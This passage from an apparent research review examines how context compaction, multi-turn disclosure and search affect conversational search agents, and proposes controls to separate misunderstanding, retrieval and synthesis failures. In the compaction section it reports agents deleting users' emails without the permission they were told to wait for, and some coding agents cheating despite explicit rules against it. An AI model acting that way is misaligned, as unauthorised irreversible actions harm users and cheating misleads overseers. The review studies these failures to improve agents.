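| Kimi K2.6 | Local memory | 0.23 | 26.9 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Standard | 0.20 | 24.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Sub-agents | 0.08 | 26.0 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Local memory | 0.25 | 24.4 | 21.3 |

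Neither helped much. Notes made compaction more frequent, since writing and reading them also takes up space. In a third test, the agents carried lessons from the first 50 tasks over to the next 50, which changed F1 by less than 1 point. The paper concludes that better frameworks won't solve the problem and that models have to improve.

This conclusion is weaker than it looks because Kimi and Qwen rarely overflow their context windows, so they had little to gain. Sub-agents cut Qwen's compactions by 0.12 per run. Even if each compaction lowered the score by the full 11.2 points, that reduction would add only 1.3 points, and Qwen's professional F1 rose by 1.5. The small gain is therefore compatible with compaction being very harmful, but it doesn't prove it, because sub-agents also more than doubled the number of tool calls and a difference of 1.5 points could easily be noise. GPT-5.4 would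 have been a much better model to test, since it could have gained up to 6 points.

Comparing frameworks doesn't settle the question either. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Seed2.0 Pro all compacted more often in OpenClaw than with ReAct but scored slightly higher, presumably because the frameworks differ in many other ways.

### Short conversations go wrong too

Some of the apparent damage from compaction may come from conversation itself. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one of the originals, the user asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds one fact per message.

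Fifteen models scored an average of 39 percent lower on the split instructions than on the originals. When the same pieces arrived together in a bulleted list, the models kept 95 percent of their original performance, so the new wording was not the main problem. Compaction was not the main problem either, since most of these conversations were very short. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, performance dropped as soon as the instruction came in two parts.

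The models mainly became less consistent. Their scores in good runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16 percent, while the difference between good and bad runs of the same instruction more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models often answered before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on their early answers. On four of the six tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 with the full instruction and 59.1 with the split one. Repeating everything the user had already said in each new message raised the average only to 65.3.

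*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes models' worse performance in conversation to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret it, rather than to a loss of ability. It adds a second model that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions, much like the rewriting model in Clarify-Then-Search, and this reduced the performance loss significantly.

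Adding a search step does not remove the problem. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, took 750 questions that each require several facts, split each one across several messages, and retrieved passages at every turn. Answer quality fell by 11.7 percent when the search query contained all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3 percent when it contained only the latest one. Part of the loss came from rewording the questions in conversational language, which made plain keyword search, for example, find far fewer of the right passages. But even when the full question and the conversation both retrieved every passage they needed, answers in the conversation scored 11.6 points lower.

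Newer models still have this weakness. Tack and colleagues found that revealing details gradually lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 65 to 46 percent on 100 search questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp, though GPT-5.1's fell only from 49 to 45. In database conversations where the user switched tasks, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent when each turn restated everything the user currently wanted, compared with 80 percent on the original questions. A *VibeSearchBench* agent would probably have the same weakness even with an unlimited context window.

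### Changing the window while keeping the task

To measure the effect of compaction itself, researchers have to vary it on the same tasks. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, did this with long programming and research tasks, triggering compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The performance of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 changed little across this range, and GPT-5.4 did no worse in runs with 16 or more compactions. The older GPT-5.3-Codex was more sensitive to the threshold. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, it scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens or more.

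GPT-5.4 coped with 16 compactions in one setting, but in *VibeSearchBench* its F1 after two compactions was less than half its F1 after none. Task difficulty could explain much of the difference. So could the kind of work, because a programming agent can reread the progress it saved in files, while a search agent under ReAct has only its summary. Salle and colleagues tested only a few tasks from each benchmark, so they could also have missed a small effect.

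*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested much smaller context limits on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. The pass rate fell as the limit shrank, and it fell more on longer tasks, even though the agent could look up anything it had forgotten. At moderate limits, keeping only the most recent steps worked as well as a summary. In the game buyer's conversation, that method would delete the earliest conditions first.

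In their most useful experiment, they took 590 points where compaction had occurred, restored the apps to the same state, and let the agent continue with either its recent history or a summary of it. On the first action, agents with the summary had about 11 more blocked or failed actions per 100 attempts. The task and the situation were identical, so difficulty can't explain the difference. These results come from one model, MiniMax-M3, and the size of the effect may be quite different at 256,000 tokens. But the same method would work for *VibeSearchBench*. Researchers could stop a GPT-5.4 run at the limit, then continue it once from a summary and once with the whole history in the model's larger window.

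Search agents that start with a complete question often do best with a cruder method called discard-all, which deletes the whole history and restarts from the original question. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) gained about 10 points on BrowseComp this way. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) compared four methods on 200 BrowseComp tasks, and a team of agents came first, discard-all second and summaries last. *GLM-5* (2026) reached 75.9 percent by combining discard-all with a rule that keeps only the most recent rounds in full. *Rufus-Air* (2026) argues that discard-all works by giving the model several independent attempts at the question, and reports scores from a single attempt with a scratchpad for key findings.

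Lower limits have drawbacks even there. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that they led to fewer inconclusive searches, but also to more tool calls and more unfinished runs.

With discard-all, the agent helping the game buyer would restart from "good new games" and lose every condition the buyer had added since. A method that performs well on BrowseComp can therefore fail in a dialogue unless it also keeps the user's later messages.

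Compaction doesn't always hurt, because a long history can confuse a model. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests how well personal agents use evidence from earlier in a conversation. One small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, recovered much of its performance after compaction, while Claude Haiku 4.5 kept getting slightly worse.

### Whether the user's conditions survive

A final score can't show whether an agent forgot a fact or a condition the user set. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, checked directly whether conditions survived. In their first experiment, a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until they said so. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of these the summary had dropped the instruction. When the user's next message repeated the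 instruction, the agent deleted emails without permission in only 13 sessions.

They then inserted instructions like this into long conversations and research sessions of about 100,000 tokens. On average, only 17 percent of the instructions remained in the summary after a compaction. Summaries of shorter histories kept more, up to about 90 percent at 10,000 tokens in one setting, and instructions near the end usually fared better than those at the start. Inserted instructions may be easier to lose than real ones because they have little to do with the surrounding text. But in coding sessions with constraints present from the start, no method kept more than 28.6 percent of them.

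Salle and colleagues found that later summaries omitted more of the user's constraints. In one of their programming tasks, which had three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted an average of 0.9 rules and the tenth omitted 1.9, although the prompt asked the model to keep the user's constraints. GPT-5.4 omitted 1.8 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.5. However, some agents had begun to cheat before the first summary and may have omitted rules they were already breaking.

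These experiments mostly concern how an agent should behave, whereas the game buyer's conditions describe the result. That difference seems to affect how much compaction loses. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that compaction lost 19 percent of the user's constraints overall. It lost 6 percent of requirements for what to build, about 36 percent of instructions on how to work, and 37 percent of those on what to leave alone.

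A 6 percent loss rate would still be a problem for a user with many conditions. The game buyer has seven, from the release year to the DICE Award. If a summary lost each condition independently 6.2 percent of the time, the chance of losing at least one would be 1 − 0.938⁷, or about 36 percent. Losses probably come in clusters, which would lower the true figure, but a second or third compaction would raise it.

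Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy in which a small model reads only the user's messages, keeps a separate list of constraints and attaches it to every summary. With this method, 90 to 95 percent of the constraints survived. On test questions with two possible answers, agents followed the constraints 93 to 96 percent of the time when they had the list, compared with about 54 percent when they didn't.

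A list that only grows would wrongly keep "waterproof" after the hiker replaces it with "breathable". Keeping the user's messages word for word and in order would also preserve the change of mind. *VibeSearchBench* could check every summary for the conditions the simulated user has revealed without new labels, because its scripts also record those conditions at each stage.

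## Separating failures of understanding from failures of retrieval and synthesis

Suppose a hiker with wide feet asks for "good hiking boots", and the agent recommends a pair that comes only in a standard width. The agent may never have asked about fit, which is a failure of understanding. It may have asked but missed the maker's page that lists the widths, which is a failure of retrieval. Or it may have read the page but listed another boot's wide sizes under this pair when merging its notes, which is a failure of synthesis. A benchmark that scores only the recommendation gives the same score in all three cases.

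Each failure can also cause another. An agent that doesn't ask about fit will search for "best hiking boots", and the reviews it finds may not mention width, so its comparison table has no column for width. An agent that misses the maker's page may not learn that boots come in several widths, and then has no reason to ask which one the user needs. If the table wrongly shows a wide pair under $150, the agent can end the conversation too early.

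### What the full-information gap measures

The most common way to separate these causes is to compare the ordinary run with the full-information condition:

gap = score with full information − score in the conversation

Deng and colleagues separated failures of understanding from failures of retrieval and synthesis in InteractComp by showing models the hidden context. Tao and colleagues did the same for DiscoBench by using unambiguous versions of the questions.

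| | GPT-5 on InteractComp | Gemini 3.1 Pro on DiscoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the conversation | 13.73% | 40.8% |
| Score with full information | 67.88% | 81.0% |
| Gap | 54.15 points | 40.2 points |
| Still wrong with full information | 32.12% | 19.0% |

The gap is not quite the share of failures due to misunderstanding, and the last row is not quite the share due to poor searching.

InteractComp's full-information run lists search as available but allows only one round, so the model's single action has to be its answer. GPT-5's score of 67.88 percent therefore measures how often it could name something like Hornussen from memory after reading a full description. Poor searches can't explain the 32 percent it got wrong. With ten rounds of searching it might have scored higher, in which case the gap understates how much the hidden context helps.

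The two InteractComp scores also seem to cover slightly different sets of questions. All eight full-information scores that Deng and colleagues report match a whole number of correct answers out of 193, not out of the benchmark's 210 questions. GPT-5's gap on the full set would be between 49 and 57 points, depending on how it would have done on the other 17. This range doesn't change the conclusion, but it is too wide for the decimals to be meaningful.

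DiscoBench's comparison does include searching, but the restored details both clarify the request and make searching easier. The name of the GWB Indie Game Awards, for example, identifies the Pathea game the user means and is also an excellent search phrase. Some of the 40 points may therefore come from easier retrieval. That is still a benefit of knowing what the user wants, but an agent with a better search engine might have needed the detail less.

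Both gaps also combine several failures of communication. The agent may ask nothing, ask about the wrong thing, get too narrow a reply, or ignore what it hears. Laban and colleagues found that models do worse when the same information arrives over several messages, so even perfect elicitation might not close either gap. A control could deliver all the facts over the same number of messages without the agent asking for them. The difference between that run and the ordinary conversation would measure elicitation, and the rest of the gap would measure how well the agent uses information spread over a conversation.

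Comparing gaps across models can also be misleading. Tao and colleagues tested five models on the original questions, with and without the search tool, and on the unambiguous versions.

| Model | Original, no search | Original | Unambiguous | Gap | Original as a share of unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.9% | 40.8% | 81.0% | 40.2 | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.8% | 35.5% | 74.4% | 38.9 | 48% |
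| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 2.4% | 43.1% | 71.4% | 28.3 | 60% |
| Hunyuan-3.0 | 2.9% | 16.1% | 45.5% | 29.4 | 35% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.8% | 16.1% | 42.9% | 26.8 | 38% |

MiniMax has the smallest gap, but it fails more than half of the unambiguous questions, so it has fewer points to lose. It loses a larger share of its score on those questions than Gemini, DeepSeek or Doubao does. Researchers should report both the gap and this ratio.

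Models with similar scores can depend on search to very different degrees. Gemini and Doubao score within 3 points of each other on the original questions, but without the search tool, Gemini keeps nearly half of its score and Doubao almost none. Doubao's result clearly supports Tao and colleagues' conclusion that DiscoBench can't be solved from memory alone, but Gemini's supports it only partly.

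Ambiguity can also reduce searching. MiniMax used nearly five times as many input tokens on the unambiguous questions as on the originals, probably because DiscoBench stops a run at the first wrong answer, so an agent that understands the early steps gets to research the later ones. Gemini, however, used slightly fewer tokens on the unambiguous questions. Still, a low search count on an ambiguous task may result from misunderstanding rather than a separate weakness.

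### Why GPT-5 did better without search

Deng and colleagues also tested eight models on InteractComp with different combinations of tools. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Memory only | Search only | Asking only | Search and asking | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.6 | 9.5 | 25.2 | 13.7 | 67.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 5.2 | 8.8 | 12.9 | 10.0 | 71.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.4 | 7.3 | 12.4 | 10.3 | 70.0 |
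| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.1 | 8.3 | 15.2 | 11.7 | 65.3 |
| GLM-4.5 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 14.3 | 7.1 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.9 | 7.3 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 59.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 40.9 |

No model scored higher when it could both ask and search than when it could only ask, and GPT-5's score fell by almost half when search was added. This is odd, because an agent can always ignore an extra tool.

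GPT-5 stopped after an average of 4.3 of its ten rounds, which left plenty of rounds for questions after its searches, so the round limit is not the reason.

More likely, models search instead of asking. GLM-4.5 is the clearest case. With both tools, it asked only about four questions across all 210 tasks and scored about the same as with search alone. When it could only ask, its score doubled. GPT-5 asked about 1.3 questions per task when it had both tools. The agents are instructed to gather evidence on every missing detail, and they may treat a search as enough even if the detail exists only in the user's head. The forced-questioning experiment fits this explanation. When GPT-5 had both tools and was required to ask at least two questions, it asked 4.4 per task and scored 24 percent on a sample of 50, close to its score with asking alone.

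Search results may also have misled the models, because a vague question tends to bring up pages about the famous distractor. However, all eight models scored higher with search alone than from memory, so searching did no harm on average when they knew nothing about the hidden context. It could still lead a model away from an answer it had almost reached after a useful reply.

Deng and colleagues don't report how many questions GPT-5 asked in the asking-only runs, which would help explain its higher score there. If it asked four or five per task, the extra questions are probably the reason. If it asked only one or two, the search results are the more likely explanation.

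Asking seems to help because it reveals which attributes the user has in mind. Deng and colleagues say it helps because the distinguishing attributes are not in the model's memory, but their full-information results suggest otherwise. GPT-5 named two thirds of the targets in that setting without searching, so its memory must contain a good deal about most of them. For example, it may well have learned that Hornussen players hit a puck, but it hasn't been told that the user is thinking of a sport with a puck.

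### Changing only the questioner

Clarify-Then-Search (Huang et al.) isolates understanding in another way, by changing only the model that asks the questions. One question from Qwen3-235B raised the score less than half as much as one from GPT-5.2. WebDancer did the searching in both cases, so the gap can't be due to Qwen being worse at searching.

This depends on the fixed parts staying neutral. If the rewriter filled in missing details by guessing, a poor question could get credit for a lucky guess. Huang and colleagues tested this by replacing ERNIE with GPT and Claude. When the user had answered "unknown", the rewritten query left that detail open in at least about 99 percent of cases. The simulated user was less stable, as two different models in that role agreed on whether the hidden query answered a question in only 87 to 89 percent of cases. The share of unanswered questions differs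 by 10 percentage points between the best and worst questioners, so the choice of user model could affect which questioner looks better on that measure.

The method compares questioners well, but it doesn't show why 74 points are still missing after GPT-5.2's question. The loss could come from constraints the model never asked about, pages WebDancer missed, or nuggets that even a second run on the full query would not recover. The questioner also has to ask before any search is run, so it can't ask questions prompted by the results, such as which of two prize-winning games the user means.

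Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, add a filter that removes much of the uncertainty about the rest of the score. They study agents that turn requests into SQL database queries. They first gave Claude Opus 4.8 every clarification in advance and kept only the tasks it then solved, 171 of 300 in one set and 225 of 600 in another, so full-information accuracy on these tasks is 100 percent by construction. They kept the model, tools and simulated user the same when comparing ways of managing questions.

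On the 171 tasks, Claude succeeded 22.8 percent of the time from the request alone and 74.3 percent when it could ask questions. It was able to write the SQL for the other 26 percent, although it may have solved a few of them by luck in the filtering run. When Li and colleagues told it to ask ten questions, accuracy rose to 88.9 percent, so most of those failures evidently came from asking too few questions.

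A drawback of the filter is that it discarded 43 percent of one set and more than 60 percent of the other. The discarded tasks may be the ones where a small misunderstanding and a difficult query make each other worse. DiscoBench could apply the same filter by keeping only the questions Gemini answers correctly in their unambiguous form. Gemini would answer at most about half of those questions correctly in their original form.

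### What labels in a transcript can tell

A third approach is to read the transcripts of failed runs and label what went wrong. Deng and colleagues did this for three models, using four categories.

| Category | What the agent did | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Answered with hardly any interaction | 70.5% | 23.4% | 1.0% |
| Identification error | Searched and asked, but settled on a wrong candidate | 17.1% | 67.6% | 87.8% |
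| Ineffective questioning | Asked about attributes that the context lacks, or about the wrong thing | 5.6–8.8% | 5.6–8.8% | 5.6–8.8% |
| Retrievability failure | Failed to find evidence despite several searches | 1.1–5.6% | 1.1–5.6% | 1.1–5.6% |

Judging by the category names alone, retrieval accounts for at most 5.6 percent of any model's failures, but "identification error" describes an outcome more than a cause and may include many more retrieval failures.

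In the failed Hornussen run, for example, the agent asked whether the projectile was a ball ("no") or a puck ("yes"), whether players hit it with sticks ("yes"), and whether the sport was played on ice ("I don't know"). It searched for a puck sport with alternating offence and defence, a puck sport with protective gear and turns, and a "hockey variant". Every result was about hockey, and the agent answered "ice hockey" with a confidence of 75.

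Deng and colleagues present this as a case of insufficient clarification, and the agent never asked about the wooden boards or the fan-shaped field. It could equally be a retrieval failure. The agent knew that players take turns hitting a puck with something like a stick, and a better search might have found Hornussen from that. The agent also failed at synthesis. Its answer, ice hockey, contradicts the original question because ice hockey players don't take turns hitting the puck, so the agent could have rejected it without any more information.

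A fairer test would resume the run after the fourth question and change one thing at a time. One copy of the agent would get the rest of the hidden context, another a page about Hornussen, and a third only an instruction to check its answer against every part of the question. If all three copies avoided the mistake, there would be little point in arguing over which label is correct. Deng and colleagues give no agreement figure for their labels, so it is unclear whether a second reader would have sorted the runs the same way.

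Labelling failures takes less judgement when researchers know exactly what they removed from a question. *ODUTQA-MDC* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 25,105 questions about 209 tables on property, land auctions and company finance. Each question comes from a template linked to an SQL query, so the researchers know whether an incomplete question lacks the column, the table or the condition. The simulated user supplies a correction only if the system has correctly identified the gap. When a system uses the wrong table, researchers can check whether it failed to notice that the city was missing or learned the city and still chose the wrong table. About a fifth of the questions are complete, so researchers can also measure how well a system finds tables when nothing is missing.

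Li and colleagues combine two facts about each run: whether the final result is correct, and whether the agent asked about every marked ambiguity.

| | Asked about every ambiguity | Left at least one unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | Grounded success | Ungrounded success |
| Wrong result | Wrong despite asking | Silent failure |

A "wrong despite asking" category, which is not among their named categories, would be useful in a search benchmark because it would contain the runs where poor questioning is no longer the obvious explanation for failure. Silent failures are harder to interpret because an agent may skip a question, guess that detail correctly, and then fail for an unrelated reason.

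The categories can still help researchers judge a remedy. Li and colleagues found that Claude often planned good questions but did not ask them, averaging 4.1 planned and 3.3 asked across the 171 tasks. Their method, PlanPool, keeps the planned questions in a list outside the conversation, and the agent must ask or deliberately drop each one before it answers. PlanPool raised the share of ambiguities the agent asked about from 80.8 to 87.5 percent and lowered silent failures from 10.5 to 8.2 percent, compared with a plan kept only in the prompt.

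### When a missed page looks like an unasked question

In DiscoBench, an agent that asks a good question gets a clue, however badly it has searched so far. In the two printed scripts of *VibeSearchBench*, by contrast, 13 of the 19 steps from one stage to the next require the agent to deliver some piece of research, and only six depend on a question.

Suppose the game buyer's agent has found the price of every game on the list but not the minimum graphics card for one of them. The buyer keeps asking for it and doesn't mention in-app purchases. If the agent never finds it, the buyer never states the later conditions, from the business model to the art awards. The agent's final graph then lacks all of these facts, and an analyst could easily conclude that the agent failed to find out what the buyer wanted, when it actually failed to retrieve one page about a graphics card.

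Poor questioning can look like poor retrieval in the same way. An agent that never asks about art teams has no reason to look up the DICE Awards, so it recovers none of the award facts. A list of missing triples can't show whether the agent searched badly or failed to find out what to search for.

Some of the error analysis in *VibeSearchBench* is hard to interpret. On everyday tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 34 percent of the reference facts in runs where it opened at least one page, and 22 percent in runs where it relied on search extracts. The paper treats this as evidence that the extracts contain too little information, which is plausible. But more complete answers also unlock more of the script, so some of the difference may come from the agent hearing more of the user's needs rather than from the pages themselves.

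*VibeSearchBench* reports no full-information run to compare with its best F1 of 30.30. If Claude Opus 4.6 scored 35 with the user's whole script in its opening prompt, the conversation would account for little of the loss. If it scored 70, the conversation would account for most of it. The test would be easy to run, because the researchers could join the user's scripted lines into one request. They would have to edit lines that respond to something the agent has just said, such as the calculus student's surprise at how long the priority dispute isolated British mathematicians.

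Another control could separate disclosure from retrieval by having the user state the next need after every reply, even if the agent's research was incomplete. If the agent scored much higher than in the ordinary version, this would show that the user had been withholding needs because the agent hadn't met the conditions for disclosure. This version wouldn't test elicitation, so it should supplement the original.

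### Supplying the goal, the documents and the facts

Researchers could measure all three kinds of failure on the same tasks by taking over one part of the agent's work at a time:

1. Run the ordinary conversation.
2. Give the agent the hidden goal, so that it doesn't need to ask.
3. Add the relevant documents, so that it doesn't need to search the web.
4. Add the relevant facts from those documents, so that it only has to combine them.

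The following scores are invented to show the arithmetic.

| What the agent receives | Invented score |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the conversation | 20 |
| The goal | 50 |
| The goal and the documents | 75 |
| The goal, the documents and the facts | 90 |

Supplying the goal adds 30 points, the documents 25 and the facts 15. The agent still loses 10 points when it has all three, because of poor synthesis in the narrow sense, or mistakes by the grader or in the reference. On these numbers, misunderstanding seems to be the biggest problem.

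But this conclusion depends on the order in which the goal and the documents are supplied. Suppose the researchers also run the agent with the documents but without the goal, and it scores 60 (another invented number). Supplying the documents first adds 40 points, and then supplying the goal adds only 15.

| Order of the first two steps | Points credited to the goal | Points credited to the documents |
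|---|---|---|
| Goal, then documents | 30 | 25 |
| Documents, then goal | 15 | 40 |

The agent is the same in both rows, but its retrieval now looks much worse than its understanding. Supplying the documents appears to help so much because they also reveal the user's goal. An agent that receives a page about Hornussen doesn't need to ask which sport the user means.

The researchers could prevent this by including equally detailed pages about baseball and ice hockey. The documents alone would then be of little use to an agent that doesn't know what the user wants. If the agent scored 30 instead of 60 with only the documents, and still scored 75 with both the documents and the goal, the documents would add 10 points and the goal 45. Misunderstanding would then seem to account for even more of the lost points than it did in the original order.

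None of these divisions is the correct one, because the effects of the goal and the documents depend on each other. Publishing the scores for all four combinations of goal and documents would be better than averaging the two orders. The average, known as the Shapley value, would give a single figure for each cause but hide the dependence, which may be the most useful thing to know. A developer who can only improve the agent's questions should look at how much the goal adds without the documents, since that is the agent's actual situation.

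Some of the material for such a test already exists. Huang and colleagues have a full query for every vague one, an archive of the evidence WebDancer retrieved, and the nuggets drawn from it. These could serve as the goal, the documents and the facts, respectively. The last step, giving the agent the facts, would make the task very easy because those are the statements it is graded on, but it would at least show how many points are lost in writing and grading.

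*VibeSearchBench* lists an average of 140 source pages per task. These may not all fit in the context window, and forcing them in could cause compaction, which would add a new source of error. The agent could instead search a small collection of only those pages. Each condition would also need several runs. In *VibeSearchBench*, the best of three attempts at a task beats the average attempt by about 4 to 6 F1 points, so a similar difference between single runs of two conditions would be weak evidence that the conditions differ.

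### Fixed documents and facts too new to remember

On the open web, it is hard to tell whether an agent missed a page or the search engine never returned it. Tao and colleagues warn that their search service can return different results for the same query on different days, so a run may fail because of this rather than because the agent mishandled ambiguity. They recommend testing all agents within a short period and saving the raw search results so others can replay them.

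BrowseComp-Plus has agents search a fixed collection of documents. For each question, labels mark which documents support the answer, which are irrelevant, and which look relevant but don't help. Researchers can therefore check whether a supporting document appeared in the agent's search results and, if it did, whether the agent used it.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that four models used the supporting evidence they had retrieved only 25 to 32 percent of the time. Evidence counted as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds, so the measure misses later use and penalises a model that already knew the fact. Even so, the result suggests that many failures happen after the model has retrieved the right document, when a better search engine would not help.

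The same study traced the idea behind each search query and found that more than half came from the model itself rather than from a retrieved document. Labeling queries this way could settle part of the argument about the Hornussen run. If the printed transcript is in chronological order, the agent asked about ice before it searched for anything. The idea of hockey would then have come from its own memory, and the searches would only have reinforced it.

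*LiveBrowseComp* also reports a test that removed documents instead of supplying them. The researchers took every supporting document out of the BrowseComp-Plus collection and let six models search what was left. On average, the models found the right answer in at least one of four attempts on 26.1 percent of questions from memory, but on only 6.2 percent when they searched the stripped collection. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5 to 8.0 percent.

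The study concludes that models mostly use search to confirm guesses they have already made. That may be true, but part of the drop could be reasonable caution. An agent that finds no support for its guess may abandon it, which the benchmark scores as a failure.

This result makes it more plausible that search results misled GPT-5 on InteractComp. Searching didn't lower scores there when the models couldn't ask questions, but no model scored above 8 percent from memory, so scores had little room to fall. After asking a few good questions, GPT-5 may often have identified the right answer, and a page of results about baseball could have led it to change that answer.

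The substitution test will also underestimate how much the documents contribute if the agent already knows the answer, because the agent will then succeed without them. Researchers can detect this by first running every task without tools.

Benchmarks can also use facts too new for the model to know. *LiveBrowseComp* contains 335 questions, each depending on something published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Its sources include databases of films, video games, sports results, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities, and it excludes widely reported events. Every model scored below 2 percent when answering from memory.

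With search, eleven models scored between 28.0 and 43.2 percent on the new questions, 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. The new questions are probably not inherently much harder, since people using only web search solved 31 percent of them and 30 percent of the BrowseComp questions. Some rankings also changed. For example, GLM-5.1 led DeepSeek-V3.2 by 68.0 to 51.4 percent on BrowseComp but trailed it by 33.9 to 37.6 percent on the new questions. GLM-5.1's lead on BrowseComp may have come partly from memorized information, although the two benchmarks also differ in subject matter.

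The questions in *LiveBrowseComp* are complete, so they test retrieval and synthesis but not whether the agent understands its user. A future benchmark could hide a few details of such a question, let a simulated user reveal them, and give every agent the same labelled collection of recent documents. Since these would be new to the agent, it couldn't answer from memory, and researchers could see from the log what it asked, found and used. The researchers would have to replace the questions regularly, because models released in late 2026 may have been trained on facts that were new at the beginning of the year.
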